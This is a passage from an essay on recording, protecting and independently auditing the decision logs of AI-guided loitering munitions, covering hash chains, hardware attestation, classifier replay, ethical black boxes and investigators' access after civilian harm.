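Video and detection records take up little storage. A 20-minute flight with video at 8 megabits a second produces 1.2 gigabytes. Recording ten detections per frame, at 30 frames a second and 100 bytes per detection, adds 36 megabytes. A 128-gigabyte memory card would hold the records of about 100 such flights.

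Video at that rate is compressed, however, so it differs slightly from the images the classifier received. Uncompressed high-definition colour video would take about 224 gigabytes per flight. A sensible compromise is to keep compressed video of the whole flight, plus exact copies of the image patches the classifier processed just before the attack. For one target, patches of 200 by 200 pixels covering the last ten seconds add only 36 megabytes.

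Data is harder to recover from a weapon that destroys itself in the attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes sending the pre-attack data to the control station immediately and storing it there. He designed this for remotely operated weapons, which need a communication link anyway, but an autonomous weapon may not have one. If jamming had started at 14:16 in the example, the station would have no data about the vehicle, and investigators could make neither finding.

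A partly jammed link that cannot carry video may still carry scores, since the detections need only about 0.24 megabits a second. If the link is completely jammed, the force could use a memory unit built to survive the explosion, or film the attack from a second drone. The memory unit adds weight, and somebody has to recover it, possibly from behind enemy lines. The second drone could be shot down.

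The settings and approvals recorded on the ground before launch survive in any case, and the force can store the software version and the intelligence about local traffic with them. During the flight, the control station can record when the link failed, and therefore when the operator could no longer intervene.

Surviving logs can also give a misleading picture of how a weapon performs. If munitions that find no target return with their logs intact, while those that attack under jamming leave none, the force will have its best data on flights that ended without an attack.

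### Making changes detectable

An officer who fears blame might want to change the 0.74 in the log to 0.94. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns any data into a short code, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly find other data that give the same one. To protect a whole log, the recorder chains the codes:

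$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $h_{i-1}$ is the code computed for the record before it, $\|$ means joining the two, and $H$ is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$, such as the hash of the mission settings. If someone alters record 4, its code and all later codes no longer match.

Someone who controls the entire log can defeat the chain by altering record 4 and recomputing every later code, unless someone else already holds the last code. Gubrud and Altmann proposed that an international organisation hold such codes, under a treaty that would require a human decision for each use of force. In their scheme, a "glass box" with publicly known hardware and software computes a hash of each engagement record and stores it with the time. Inspectors collect the hashes, and the state keeps the records.

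The organisation can later ask for a record and check it against the hash. It could choose attacks at random or in response to suspicions. Altmann expects these checks to happen within months, probably not much more than a year after the attack, once the data no longer matter to the fighting. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. He notes, however, that the scheme still needs development, testing and a systematic study of ways to cheat.

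An enemy who captures a recorder and extracts its secret key could forge entries. A 1997 report by Bellare and Yee, cited in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), addresses this through "forward integrity". The recorder regularly replaces its key and deletes the old one, so someone who captures it at 14:20 cannot rewrite what it stored at 14:17 without detection.

None of this proves that the original entries were true. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares a signed software log to a logbook that the crew write themselves. If the operator has secretly installed a different model, the log can be complete and correctly signed but still name the wrong one. Sokolov proposes a security chip that measures which software the device loads and signs that measurement together with a hash of the outcome.

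He tested the idea on a simulated chip. The checking software detected when he changed the value representing the model, reused an old signature or substituted a false outcome. The test shows that the procedure can work, but it used neither real security hardware nor an actual model file. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Running the classifier again

Investigators can rerun the recorded software version on the stored image, which is called replay. If the logged confidence score for "tank" is 0.93 and the replay gives 0.41, then the log, the stored image or the recorded version is probably wrong. Investigators can also test what would have happened with the threshold at 0.95, or compute explanations of the score, although these may not reflect how the software produced it.

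An honest replay can still give a slightly different score. Neural networks add up very many numbers, and a chip rounds the intermediate results, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits:

$$(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 1000 \qquad\qquad 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 1001$$

As Sokolov explains, chips that do many calculations in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded, so an exact replay requires the same fixed sequence of calculations. Chips keep enough digits that the differences are usually tiny, but a score of 0.9002 could become 0.8998 and fall below a threshold of 0.9. Investigators should agree on a tolerance before they compare scores, and treat the original score as the one that triggered the attack.

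Larger differences can come from compressed images or from random choices inside the software, such as those dropout makes. *AUDITA* (2026) cites an earlier accountability system, CSAR, that solved the problem of randomness by logging the random choices along with the inputs. Tracking software also depends on its results from previous frames, so one image isn't enough to replay it.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on automated cars, describes systems that save snapshots of their full state and re-execute what followed. It warns that logging every event correctly is very hard in fast systems with many components. Even a perfect replay covers only the inputs that the weapon received. If a stricter threshold had made the munition fly on, its camera would have recorded different images, and the log does not contain them.

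### Flight recorders, cars and the ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement, including autopilot settings. Sokolov argues that these recorders are credible because the manufacturer seals them and an investigator independent of the airline opens them. Manufacturers could easily seal a military recorder too, but investigators would find it harder to recover. Airliners rarely crash, and investigators can usually search the wreckage, whereas a loitering munition is meant to destroy itself in places its owner may not control.

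Rules for cars are a closer model for recording who was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. US road-safety guidance quoted in *Fast or Accurate?* calls for recording all information relevant to an event so that others can reconstruct it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that robots and drones have no equivalent to the traceability rules for vehicle software, and warns that the first such rule may come only after an incident.

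Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard for robots that interact with people, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). In the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The recorder also stores the robot's time separately from its own, in case the two clocks disagree.

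The draft would need changes before it could be used for a weapon. Camera images, commands and the reasons for decisions are all optional, so a recorder could comply while leaving out most of what an investigator needs. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic function, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes. Overwriting must also stop as soon as the weapon attacks, or data recorded on a long flight home could replace the record of the engagement.

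In a rare test of such a recorder, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged two incidents with a man in a powered exoskeleton and asked volunteer investigators to explain them. The investigators were confident that he fell after a power failure, because every recorded value dropped to zero. They couldn't be sure whether he had pushed a colleague earlier, because a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. A weapon's recorder should therefore also report its own faults before launch, so that someone can fix them.

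A simple audit could check for such gaps. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes measuring whether the log links each factor in a decision to a specific sensor reading. Suppose the munition attacked because it detected a tank, was inside its permitted area and had time left. If the log holds the image and the time but no position reading, it supports only two of the three factors.

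### Objections to keeping and sharing logs

Logs can reveal what a force's sensors can see and how its crews fight. Armed forces will object to them for this reason, which justifies delaying publication and restricting access, but not failing to keep logs. A hash reveals nothing about the record behind it, and the state can later disclose only the parts that an inquiry needs. Still, if outsiders see neither the data nor the model, they have to rely on the force's own summary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the law professor Ashley Deeks, whose book *The Double Black Box* examines how government secrecy combines with the opacity of AI.

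Encryption can reduce the risk from capture. The recorder can encrypt its data with a public key while the private key stays at headquarters, so the recorder cannot decrypt its own log. An enemy who captures the weapon would still get its hardware, and perhaps the model, but those are at risk with or without a log.

Contractors may refuse to hand over models they regard as their property. *Compliance by Design II* notes that proprietary algorithms already limit how thoroughly governments can examine weapons, and that frequent updates make it harder to keep records current. A government has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to preserve every version of the model used in operations and to allow replay on a sealed computer, where investigators can enter images and read scores without copying the model.

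US procurement rules don't ensure that logs contain what a strike review needs. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's process for buying software and found weak or missing guidance on tracing models and on when to retrain them. Additional guidance filled some of the gaps, but program offices had to interpret it themselves.

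Logs may also change how people behave. An analyst who knows the system records viewing times might leave every file open for a minute without looking at it, and an operator might stop voicing doubts over a recorded line. How often weapon crews would do this is unknown. Reviewers can look for signs of real checking, such as zooming in or opening a second source, instead of relying on viewing time alone, which is easy to fake. Forces could also keep routine safety reviews separate from disciplinary cases, so that crews have less reason to fake checks or hide doubts.

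A detailed log can make hindsight bias worse. Once reviewers know that the munition hit a civilian truck, the drop in its confidence score to 0.74 looks like an obvious warning. They should first watch a replay of the operator's screen at its original speed, without being told the outcome. To judge how strong a warning the drop was, they also need logs of correct attacks, not only of mistakes. If the score dropped as far in 60 of 100 attacks on real tanks, the warning was weak, but if it did so in only two, the warning was strong.

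### Independent access

The most serious weakness is that the force under investigation usually holds the only copy of the log. Just Security notes that the law of war leaves states to decide what evidence is sufficient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the ability of "authorised parties" to reconstruct and verify a system's actions. If the commander whose unit carried out the strike decides who is authorised, even a perfect log may never reach anyone with a reason to question it.

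An independent investigator would need at least the following:

- an outside body that receives the hash of each engagement record soon after the attack;
- an automatic stop on deletion when anyone credibly reports civilian harm;
- the power to choose which records to examine, including some at random;
- the original data, the exact model, and the hardware or a tested substitute for it;
- security clearance and enough technical staff to run the replay;
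- access to witnesses and, where possible, the site.

The outside body's list of hashes could help even if a state denied that an attack took place. Each hash in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme carries a time stamp but no location, so if relatives reported an explosion at about 14:17, investigators could ask the state to account for every engagement time-stamped between 14:10 and 14:25. The list would not cover weapons that the state had never registered or fitted with a recorder. An attack under jamming would leave at most a launch record.

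States may not accept independent scrutiny of their strikes. An Alva Myrdal Centre study of 128 arms control treaties (2026) found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight, while the strongest arrangements rely on an independent body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules. Aviation is an easier case because governments and airlines both want to prevent crashes, whereas a state at war may think an accurate finding would help its enemy.

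A government could start by giving a military inspector or a parliamentary committee with cleared staff the right to demand records without the commander's consent. Such a body would be less independent than an international one, but it could compare the log with the official account while the data still exist. If the force refused to open a record whose hash it had already lodged, the inspector could at least report that the record existed and the force had withheld it.
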